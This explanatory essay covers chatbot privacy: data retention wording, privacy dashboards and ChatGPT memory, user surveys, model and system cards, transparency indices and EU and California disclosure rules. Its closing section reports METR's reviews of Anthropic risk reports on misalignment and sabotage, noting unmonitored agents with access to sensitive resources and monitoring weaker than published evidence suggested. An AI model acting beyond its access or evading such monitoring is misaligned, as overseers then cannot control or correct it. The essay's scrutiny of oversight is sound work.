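Suppose the woman with the blood-test report uses an imaginary chatbot whose policy includes the clause "We may keep your conversations for as long as necessary to provide and improve our services." If she deletes her chat, she has to guess how long the provider could keep a copy.

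Suppose also that the company erases deleted chats from its main systems within 30 days and from its backups within 90 days. Reviewers read one chat in 200 and keep a copy for two years from the day they read it. They never open a deleted chat. The table shows what the woman could infer if the company told her none, some or all of this, leaving aside court orders.

| What the company states | Longest a copy can last after she deletes the chat | Average time |
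|---|---|---|
| "As long as necessary" | No limit | She cannot tell |
| 90 days, or two years if a reviewer has read the chat | Two years | Somewhere between three months and two years |
| The same, and that reviewers read one chat in 200 | Two years | About 3.1 months |

The last figure is 0.995 × 3 months + 0.005 × 24 months. It is slightly too high, because many reviewers' copies would already be some months old when she deleted the chat.

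If the chance of a leak is one in 10,000 each month, a copy kept for three months has a risk of about 3 in 10,000, and one kept for two years has a risk of about 24 in 10,000. A user who has only the vague clause might guess that the copy lasts anywhere from one month to ten years, so her estimate of the risk could be anywhere from 1 to about 119 in 10,000. Her highest estimate is over 100 times her lowest, compared with eight times under the specific clause, where the higher figure applies to one chat in 200. The monthly chance is invented, but these ratios hardly depend on it.

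The company could replace the vague clause with this:

> We keep a conversation until you delete it. We then erase it from our main systems within 30 days and from our backups within 90. Our reviewers read about one conversation in 200, and never one that you have deleted. We keep their copies, without your name, for two years from the day they read them. A court can order us to keep conversations for longer. On 1 December 2026 no such order was in force.

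The new text is nearly five times as long as the old one, but its reading grade is about 7, down from 9.8, because its sentences are short. It is still true, and the company gives up only the freedom to change its practice without telling anyone. The new text's vagueness score is 0.57 because one of its five statements about retention contains "can". That word is correct, since the company does not control the courts. Deleting the warning would reduce the score to zero but make the clause worse.

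### Why companies hedge

Reidenberg and colleagues see two motives for vague wording. A company may be summarising a practice that happens only in some situations, or it may want to leave room for practices it has not yet adopted. They think a company can usually fix the first kind of vagueness by naming the situations. They call the second kind "at best a form of inaccuracy", because users read about a practice that does not exist. A company with specific wording has to revise its policy when its practice changes, which gives users a reason to reconsider.

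A company that promises to delete data within an exact period takes a legal risk, since a failed server can delay deletion. That risk justifies adding a safety margin, but not leaving the period out of the policy. If deletion normally takes 30 days, the company can promise 45 and still give users a deadline. The risk also justifies exceptions for events the company doesn't control, such as court orders, as long as the policy names them.

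Companies that operate in many countries also face different laws. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI renamed a section on "California privacy rights" to cover other US states and replaced the name of California's law with "local law". The new text can serve several states without constant revision, but readers have to find out which law applies to them. Legal differences are a good reason to publish regional versions, as OpenAI does, but they hardly justify vague wording about retention, since a company can list the deletion schedule for each place.

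Tao and colleagues suggest that fast product change also encourages flexible language, but their data show that companies update their wording often. They found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every ten weeks, and 13 of Anthropic's in a little over two years. Many revisions coincided with new products.

Hedging is most justified when a company describes how its models behave, because nobody can say in advance whether a model will repeat a particular person's details or get them wrong. When xAI writes that it will try to correct inaccurate personal information in Grok's answers but that this "may not be feasible", the "may" reflects a real technical limit. Even here, a company can sometimes be more informative. Mistral has told users that it is "likely" to use personal data in training, which is less comfortable to read than "may" but more useful.

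Some hedges may have no reason behind them. In October 2024, a passage on user feedback in xAI's policy closely matched one in Anthropic's policy of March 2023, and Tao and colleagues suspect that xAI borrowed it. Shared wording makes policies easier to compare, and a new company may copy an established policy to avoid leaving out something important. But a copied "may" reflects another company's uncertainty, and the company that copied it could probably replace it by asking its own engineers what the system does.

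## Privacy dashboards

Even a precise retention clause describes users' data only as a whole. A woman could learn from it that reviewers read one conversation in 200, but not whether they read the one about her blood test. A privacy dashboard could show her, because it covers one person's data.

### Showing, changing and deleting

A privacy dashboard can show users what data the company holds, let them change how it will use their data from now on, and let them delete data it already has. Only the first of these gives users information. The other two let them give the company instructions, which they have to trust it to follow.

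Many privacy screens have switches and delete buttons but don't show the stored data. ChatGPT's Data controls include a switch called "Improve the model for everyone", which lets a user allow or refuse training on her chats. The switch shows her current choice, but not which of her chats OpenAI has already put into a training dataset. A deleted chat also stays on OpenAI's systems until OpenAI erases it, but she has no screen where she can check whether it is still there.

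One switch can also control several functions, so refusing one can mean losing another. ChatGPT users once had to give up their chat history to opt out of training in the settings. Anyone who wanted to keep their history and still opt out had to file a request on OpenAI's privacy portal, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*, until the company separated the two in spring 2024. Google announced the same separation for Gemini two and a half years later.

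### What the three services show

Gemini's activity page comes closest to a full dashboard. According to Google's help page of July 2026, signed-in users who have Keep Activity switched on can read their prompts there and play or download the audio and video from Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant. They can delete a single item, a day's activity, a chosen period or everything.

Deleting an item from Gemini's activity page does not always delete related content. If a user shared a chat through a public link, the link remains after the user deletes the chat. A Gem, a version of Gemini that the user has customised, also remains after the user deletes conversations with it. Google manages public links, Gems and connected apps on separate pages, and services such as YouTube keep their own records of what Gemini did with them. Google also lists chat summaries and "personalized insights"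 among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects, but Google does not explain on its activity help page whether users can see these.

Under the settings described in July, a user who turned Keep Activity off also lost Gemini's connections to Gmail, Google Calendar, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Spotify, among others. Gemini's settings also do not control whether Google uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. People with a work or school account have even less control, because an administrator manages the settings and they may not be able to see how long their chats are kept.

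ChatGPT divides these functions among several screens, with past chats in the sidebar, saved files in the Library, the training switch under Data controls and memory under Personalization. As with Claude, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out (The AI Downside, *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default*, 2026). Some custom GPTs also send chat data to an outside service, and OpenAI warns that the recipient may keep it for more than 30 days and use it for other purposes, even in a temporary chat.

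Claude users can allow or refuse training in their privacy settings, but the most informative screen for them is their list of past chats. Anthropic's help pages explain what turning training off does, but describe no screen where a user could check whether a safety system has flagged a chat, or whether a thumbs-down two years ago caused a conversation to be kept for five years.

The table compares the three services across the seven places where a message can end up. "No" means the companies' help pages on these controls describe no such screen or button.

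| Where a copy may be | Can the user see it? | Can the user delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted chats awaiting erasure | No | She already has, and must wait |
| Safety logs | No | No |
| Memory | In part, on ChatGPT and Gemini | Yes, though deleting the chat may not be enough |
| Reviewers' copies | No | No |
| Training datasets | No | No, but she can refuse future use |
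| Trained models | No | No |

Companies have a good reason for some of these gaps. Once Google has cut the link between a reviewed chat and the user's account, it can't show her the copy, and keeping the link would expose the user's identity to reviewers. But just before cutting the link, Google could add a dated line to her activity page saying that it had sent the chat for review, without identifying the copy. A company could do the same when it adds a chat to a training dataset. Companies have a stronger reason not to disclose misuse flags, because a notice would show attackers which messages had set off the checks.

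### What ChatGPT remembers after a chat is gone

Memory is the hardest case for a dashboard because the service creates the data itself, such as an entry about lowering cholesterol derived from a question about a blood test.

In late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* described two forms of memory. Saved memories are separate entries that the user asked for or that ChatGPT stored as useful, and they stay until the user deletes them. The newer "improved memory" is a broad summary, drawn from past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, that changes over time. A reply in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, said the summary was not meant to replace saved memories, but the help page calls saved memories "legacy".

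Deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory made from it, and past chats may still mention a fact after the user deletes the memory of it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to remove it from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), Library files and connected apps.

Suppose the woman deletes the blood-test chat and the cholesterol entry, but her history still contains a chat from a week earlier in which ChatGPT suggested lentils for dinner because she was watching her cholesterol. If memory is on, ChatGPT can learn about her cholesterol again from that chat. Similarly, OpenAI says that when a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. If the clinic emailed her results to a connected Gmail account, ChatGPT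 could also learn about her cholesterol from that email.

Some of ChatGPT's memory controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the source in place. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the summary but not the chats. Turning off "Reference chat history" schedules what ChatGPT has learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps saved memories.

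OpenAI's explanations are also hard to reconcile. The company states on a shorter help page that turning saved memory off "won't delete anything that's already been remembered". According to the longer page, turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, which starts the 30-day deletion. If both pages are current, the first statement is true only of the saved entries.

The summary is also incomplete by design. OpenAI calls it a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The "Sources" list that sometimes appears under an answer may also omit some of the factors behind it. So if the woman finds nothing about cholesterol in her summary, she can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it. She can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer is generated text and may be incomplete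 or wrong.

OpenAI discloses these limits on its help page, but the warning would be more useful at the top of the summary. A better design for saved memories seems fairly simple. When a user deletes a chat, ChatGPT could list the saved memories that came from it and offer to delete them too.

A few uses of remembered information are outside the user's control or easy to overlook:

- OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.
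- If the training switch is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as on chats.
- ChatGPT may use remembered details to write web searches, so a dietary need could become part of a query.
- Turning memory off does not stop "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". OpenAI does not explain on the page what counts as high-risk or which context it uses.

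### How people react to seeing their data

Gemini's activity page is part of My Activity, a dashboard that Google introduced in 2016 for searches, YouTube videos, location and other records. Farke, Balash and colleagues tested how people react to the dashboard in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021). They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and 153 completed the study. All had used a Google account for more than three years and currently used Search, Maps and YouTube.

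The participants first rated how much Google's data collection concerned them and how often they benefited from it. They then spent two minutes on their own My Activity page, while a browser extension kept them from leaving it. Next, the extension showed each person up to nine of their own records from Search, YouTube and Maps, which were a few days, about three months or about 18 months old. The extension displayed these on the participant's own computer, so the researchers never saw them. At the end, the participants gave the same two ratings again.

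A third of the participants reacted to the page with surprise, and 54 said it held more data than they had expected. Even so, 61 people were less concerned at the end than at the start, 69 gave the same answer and only 23 were more concerned. Perceived benefit rose for 45 people and fell for 15. Only 57 planned to change a setting and 39 to use Google differently, and people often overstate such plans to researchers. One participant who planned to delete records had noticed medical searches among them.

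The fall in concern is statistically solid but modest. The study had no control group, and Farke and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. Some people who first chose the highest rating would probably have chosen a lower one the second time anyway, because they could not go higher. Farke and colleagues also state that people who began extremely concerned were 303 times as likely to reduce their concern, but they seem to have misread their statistical model. Given how the model orders the answers, 303 appears to be the odds ratio for ending with more concern, compared with people who began with none. That would be unsurprising, since worried people tend to stay more worried than others. The main finding does not depend on this figure.

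People may have become less concerned because what they found was less sinister than they had imagined. They saw a list of old searches and directions and learned that they could delete it. About three-quarters said the page helped them understand what Google collects. If this explanation is right, the dashboard worked, and their lower concern reflected better knowledge.

The other explanation is that incomplete information reassured them. My Activity showed raw records, not the interests that Google inferred from them, and it did not mention any risks. The average participant scrolled past about 100 records in the two minutes, which is enough to get an impression but not to check anything. Thirty-one people suspected that Google was not showing them everything, and one said the page showed "just what I can control on my end".

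The study cannot settle the matter, because nobody told the participants what the page left out. A follow-up could tell half of its participants and check whether their concern stayed down. If many people found more data than they expected and few became more worried, something other than the amount of data probably reassured them. Farke and colleagues suggest that a sense of control helped. That reassurance is justified only for data that the delete button removes, and in Gemini it doesn't remove the reviewers' copies. A chatbot's dashboard may therefore reassure people more than it should, although nobody in this study was using one.

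The paper similarly distinguishes the company's interest from the user's. It concludes that dashboards benefit online services by improving users' opinions of data collection, but that it is unclear whether they improve privacy.

### How many people use the controls

Few chatbot users change their privacy settings. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty et al., 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. On average, participants had taken 1.4 of the eight privacy measures listed in the survey. The most common was deleting chat history, which 66 people had done, while 50 had read the privacy policy and only 15 (7.1%) had opted out of having their data used for training.

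Only 61 people knew they could refuse training, so the 7.1% opt-out rate does not show that the other 93% agreed to it. About a quarter of the 61 opted out, assuming that they included all 15 people who did so. (The paper reports that three-quarters of the 61 had not used the option but gives the count as 41, which is two-thirds. The correct count is probably 46.) If everyone had known and had refused at the same rate, about 52 people would have opted out. This is likely an overestimate, since people who already know about the setting probably care more about privacy.

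Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 users in the United States and found that few knew much about privacy policies. When the survey described a company using people's chats to train its models, 156 participants were slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Participants were much more worried about a cyberattack on a chatbot's database, which fits the view that stored transcripts are a greater danger than training.

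Malki and colleagues also tested whether people understood the controls. They showed participants an invented settings screen, modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. Just over half (114) correctly answered that the company would not use their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 76 thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 21 thought the switch did nothing. Nearly half expected deleting their chats to remove the data from the model within a few days.

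A short label beside the switch, such as "Models we have already trained will not change", could correct this mistake. The mistake matters most to people who share something sensitive first and look for the setting afterwards, because they may believe that changing the setting undoes the sharing.

### Reports that the training switch turned itself back on

On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reported that the setting that allows training on their ChatGPT conversations was on although they had turned it off. The person who started the thread said they had reset it more than once and noted the date. Another user had turned it off the week before and found it on that morning, and a third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, said it had stayed off for months or years. This account comes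 from The AI Downside, a blog that is critical of the AI industry but found no evidence that OpenAI had done this on purpose.

On 9 September, the developer Edoardo Contente argued in a widely shared thread that OpenAI's two ways of opting out, a switch in the app and a request on the privacy portal, suggested that one alone might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux replied for OpenAI that this was "flatly false" and that the company respects either choice. OpenAI's documentation supports Sottiaux, but his reply, the clearest from OpenAI, did not address reports that opt-outs had later been reversed. On Hacker News, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company takes great care over privacy, but by 11 September nobody there had explained those reports.

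Some people who report that the switch turned back on may misremember what they chose, or may have changed the setting in one account and checked it in another. The software may also reset the switch when a subscription lapses or the app updates. Differences between devices should not be the cause, because OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* states that the setting applies to the whole account. Someone who opted out on the portal might still see the switch on in the app, since the two methods are independent, but that would not explain cases where users turned off the switch itself.

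The number of complaints in the thread reveals little about what share of accounts, if any, had the problem, because people who find the switch on are more likely to post than those who find it off. But the reports were specific enough for OpenAI to check, and it presumably has server records that would show when each setting changed.

Even a brief change would matter, because opting out again would not undo any training on chats written while the switch was on. If a fault reset the switch, OpenAI would need to find the affected accounts and exclude their chats from that period before training.

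Users currently have few ways to check whether their opt-out from training is working. In *Bug fix*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, someone looked for evidence in a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, and found a field called "isOptedOut". According to a reply, the field seems to control whether the site keeps account details in that cookie and to have nothing to do with training.

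It would be better for ChatGPT to show a dated record of changes beside the training switch, such as "Off since 14 June 2026, changed by you on the web", with earlier changes below it. Many online accounts already list recent logins this way. A user who wrongly remembered turning training off would see that she never had, and one who remembered correctly could show OpenAI when the setting changed. The record would still come from OpenAI, and it could not prove that the company had kept a user's chats out of its datasets.

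## Model cards and system cards

A privacy dashboard covers a user's own account, so even a perfect one would not show what went into the model. For that, users would have to rely on the model cards that developers publish and the much longer system cards that grew out of them. Researchers designed model cards to warn people where a model fails, and the large AI companies later built system cards around safety tests. Neither was meant mainly for people whose conversations end up in the training data.

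### The original design

A group of researchers, nearly all at Google, devised the model card after seeing organisations adopt machine-learning models without knowing where they failed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. One of the paper's examples was commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that such systems did not detect her face, and with other researchers went on to measure how much worse computer vision worked for groups such as women with darker skin. Any documentation supplied with these systems gave buyers very little information about this.

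The proposed card has nine fields. Mitchell and colleagues filled them in for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Field | What the developer writes there | The smile detector's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Builder, date, version, type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles and similar fun; not for detecting emotions |
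| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Tested by age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may matter too |
| Metrics | The measures of error and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates, with margins of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise a minimum | Another part of CelebA |
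| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and precautions | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything the other fields miss | No results by race or skin type |

The quantitative analyses are the heart of the design. A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a model works badly for some people, so the developer reports the errors group by group. For the smile detector, two of the rates were:

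false negative rate = real smiles the detector missed ÷ all real smiles

false discovery rate = wrong "smiling" verdicts ÷ all "smiling" verdicts

Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed a larger share of their smiles. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate, meaning that the detector was wrong unusually often when it labeled them as smiling. Someone looking for cheerful holiday photos can tolerate both errors, but the card lets a buyer with a more serious purpose see them in advance.

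Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and they explain why with a lawsuit. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories, so it could not have discriminated. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. The same thing can happen in a model's test results. Here are invented figures for a detector tested on 400 people:

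| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 errors in 100 | 18 errors in 100 | 20 in 200 |
| Women | 18 errors in 100 | 2 errors in 100 | 20 in 200 |
| Everyone | 20 in 200 | 20 in 200 | 40 in 400 |

The detector has a 10% error rate for men, women, younger people and older people, but it is nine times as likely to fail an older man as a younger one. A model card that reported only those four error rates would make the detector look equally accurate for everyone.

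The field for training data is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", because the data may be proprietary or under a confidentiality agreement, and then they ask only for basic facts, such as how the data divide between groups. Their second example, a Jigsaw model that scores online comments for toxicity, uses this exception. The card lists the training data as "proprietary", with a note that they include comments from forums such as those of Wikipedia and The New York Times. Someone who had posted on one of those forums could learn from the card only that her comments might be included.

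The toxicity card was better at showing how a model had changed. It compared the first version with the fifth and revealed that the first had performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". This is why Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that seven kinds of reader would use the cards, from software developers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might "use information in the card to pursue remedies". *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than affected people. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits as well.

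### From two pages to 319

OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Other large developers have since adopted the format, though Google still calls its documents model cards. A system card can cover both the model and the rest of a chat assistant, including the hidden instructions the company writes for it, known as the system prompt, and the filters that check its inputs and outputs.

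In June 2026 Anthropic released one card for two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at each major release. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than ten hours. Even Mowshowitz skipped over what had not changed much since the cards for Anthropic's three previous models.

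The content has changed as much as the length. In the June card, Anthropic reports, among other things, how often the models refuse harmless requests, how they respond to users who talk about suicide, and how well they resist attackers when working as agents. Bias, the focus of the original card, is now one topic among many. This is partly because a smile detector has one task with a right answer, while a chat assistant has countless tasks, many of which have no right answer. Anthropic therefore often compares its models with each other. It describes Mythos 5 as "broadly comparable" to two earlier models in its vulnerability to attack, which is useful mainly to customers who already use one of them.

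Some of the detail in the card is valuable. Anthropic admits that the new models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It says it largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and that it is working on a training fix for later models. A business that uses the same model through the API writes its own system prompt, so it may not benefit from that update. A company running a helpline on Claude needs to know this, and a two-page card would hardly have had room for it.

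The woman with the blood-test report will not find it, though. She depends on the card's professional readers to look up what matters to her, such as whether her conversations were used to train the model.

### Three questions about user conversations

A reader could use a system card to check whether the developer trained the model on users' conversations and, if so, under which settings and after removing what. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a short passage on training data that partly answers these questions.

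Anthropic lists several sources of training data there: public material from the internet, non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, text the company generated itself, and data from Claude users who "have opted in" to training. The list makes clear that Anthropic trained on users' conversations. In its March 2024 card for the Claude 3 models, the company had ruled out any training on users' prompts or on Claude's answers to them.

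The November card's only information on settings is the phrase "opted in." Anthropic had used the same words in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, when it did ask users first. Between the two cards, it switched to a window in which permission was already selected, but comparing the cards would not reveal this change. The phrase may still have been strictly accurate in November if all the conversations dated from before the switch, but the card doesn't date them.

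As for removal, Anthropic mentions cleaning and filtering the data, with "deduplication and classification" as examples. Deduplication deletes repeated text and classification sorts text by type or quality, so neither takes names out of a medical question. Anthropic does describe detaching chats from user IDs and filtering sensitive data, but on its help pages.

A reader who wanted the full answer would still be missing:

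- how many conversations Anthropic used, or what share of the training data they made up;
- when users wrote them;
- whether they include rated or flagged chats, the two exceptions to the opt-out;
- whether Anthropic used them in pre-training, post-training or both;
- how often the removal of personal details fails.

Disclosure about training seems no better for the later models. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists training data and training methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, despite the lengthy card.

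A system card should say how users' data was used, though Anthropic could reply that the card is about the model and that the privacy policy covers users' data. A privacy policy describes what a company may do from now on, and only a document about a particular model can state what the company did in building it. Those facts are settled by the time of release, so the company can state them definitely. A developer could write, for example: "We trained this model on about two million conversations from personal accounts with the training setting switched on, all written between October 2025 and March 2026. We removed account names from all of them. In a test on 1,000 conversations, our filter missed 3% of the telephone numbers." These figures are invented, but a company that keeps track of its datasets should have real ones, and three sentences would add little to a 319-page card.

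### How well developers fill in the cards

The evidence on ordinary model cards is now a few years old. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a wide gap between the nine-field proposal and the cards developers wrote. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The fields developers most often left empty were those that would put users off. Around three-quarters of the cards had something in the section on training, but only about one in six covered the model's limitations, a similar share covered its test results, and about one in fifty mentioned its environmental impact.

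Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a poor card or none, then tracked weekly downloads. The cards had what they call a moderate effect, so a developer on Hugging Face has some commercial reason to write one. Makers of chat assistants may not have the same reason, because their customers don't browse a catalogue of models and compare cards. Download counts also don't measure whether a card is accurate.

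Small developers on Hugging Face filled in the training section most often, but the largest companies are most secretive about training. The evidence for the large companies comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. These companies build foundation models, which are large general models that people can adapt to many tasks. The 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three annual editions, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were all in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

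Three indicators bear directly on conversations:

- Does the company disclose which of its products supply the most user data for training?
- Does it disclose how it makes the users of those products aware of this?
- Does it disclose a policy on keeping and deleting data?

On the last of these indicators, OpenAI received the point and Anthropic did not. That is hard to reconcile with the detailed retention periods on Anthropic's help pages. It is a reason not to read too much into any single indicator, since a company can publish a good deal and still not meet the scoring criteria.

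The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the measurement changed. Wan and colleagues rewrote much of the list of indicators, merging or splitting old ones and adding subjects such as monitoring after release, so scores from the two years are not directly comparable. In 2024 every company had to submit a report, in which it could publish new information. In 2025 six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not prepare one, and the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Four of the 13 were also new to the list: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. By a rough calculation from the published scores, the other nine averaged about 49, so excluding the new companies removes about half of the apparent drop.

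Even so, some of the decline is real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power, energy and carbon it took to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and changes to the list are very unlikely to explain all of that. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests in its own cards. A model trained on test questions will score higher on them, so this lack of disclosure weakens even the test scores, which look like the most solid part of a system card.

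### Cards that arrive late or not at all

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of every significant new model they released to the public. The promise was voluntary and set no deadline.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Researchers complained that the card gave too little detail, particularly about Google's own tests for dangerous abilities, and Google added more at the end of the month. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google in an open letter of breaking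 its commitments.

Google had an argument for waiting, since a developer may change an experimental model every few weeks and an early card could describe a version that no longer exists. But people using the app were sharing real information about their lives, so their risk began the day they could use it. If the full card had to wait for the final model, Google could have released a short, dated provisional card on 25 March and replaced it later.

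Other companies have also published system cards after release or not at all. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool on 2 February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of what AI can do. That reasoning may have been fair for GPT-4.1, but it lets the company decide which of its products need a card. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later.

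### What Europe and California require

Disclosure of this kind is no longer purely voluntary. In Europe, the AI Act has required documentation for general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

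| | EU code, transparency chapter | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A standard form on the model, its training and its data | A report on serious risks and safeguards, for the most powerful models | A transparency report on the model and its uses; the largest companies add summaries of their risk assessments |
| When | By release, with updates | By release, or shortly after in some cases | Before release or at the same time |
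| Who can read it | The EU's AI Office on request; companies that build on the model, in part | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if managing the risks requires one | Everyone |
| Does it cover training on conversations? | Yes, as one possible source of data | Not specifically | No |

SB 53 deals most directly with late disclosure. A developer can put the required information in a system card, but must publish the card by the day it deploys the model. The law makes an exception when a developer gives others access mainly to develop or test the model. A company could try to claim this exception for an "experimental" release, though it would have a hard time arguing that a free app open to everyone exists mainly for testing. The law doesn't cover models trained with less computing power than its threshold, however capable they are.

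The European form comes closest to answering the three questions about conversations. It lists "user data" among the sources of training data, so a regulator could learn from it that a company trained on chats. The code only encourages companies to consider making the form public, so the person who wrote the chats has no right to see it. Another European rule requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, in a document separate from the card.

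SB 53 and the European code both let companies withhold information from the public. Under SB 53, a company may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself, and keep the full text for five years. Under the European code, companies give the AI Office the safety report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions.

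### When the reviewer sees more than the public

Outsiders normally cannot judge how much a company's redactions matter, because they cannot see what was removed. In 2026, Anthropic provided an unusual chance to find out by letting METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and the risks they pose, read internal versions of reports that the public received only in redacted form.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the company's models as a group, including some it had not released, whereas a system card accompanies one release. In one section, Anthropic argues that a catastrophe caused by misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely. It supports this with a series of claims, for example that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

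Mowshowitz reviewed the public version in *Anthropic Risk Report* and was moderately reassured, provided Anthropic had not left out the worst. That was a sensible reading. The public text includes several episodes that reflect badly on the company, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that admits to such things seems less likely to be hiding others.

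METR's reviewers had access to the internal text. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

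The hidden material did not overturn the conclusion that the risk is low, but it changed the reason for believing it. If the risk is low because monitoring works, it should stay low when a stronger model arrives, but if it is low because the models are limited, each new model weakens the case. Someone with only the public version could easily have believed the more reassuring explanation, that monitoring works.

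Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR states that it changed none of its conclusions and made only minor edits after the company's comments. The reviewers worked from the report alone, so they could identify weak arguments but not facts missing from the internal text.

In March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came from outside the report, and a reviewer who sees a report before the model's release won't have it. According to the review, the public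 version of Anthropic's report omits five of the passages that METR had seen.

In November, Anthropic also redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which investigated how far AI is speeding up research at the company. METR had extensive access to internal data and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers to move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, which most redacted documents don't allow.

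On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company that alone judges whether it has crossed its own threshold can be wrong in good faith, and here an outsider with access to the evidence interpreted it differently.

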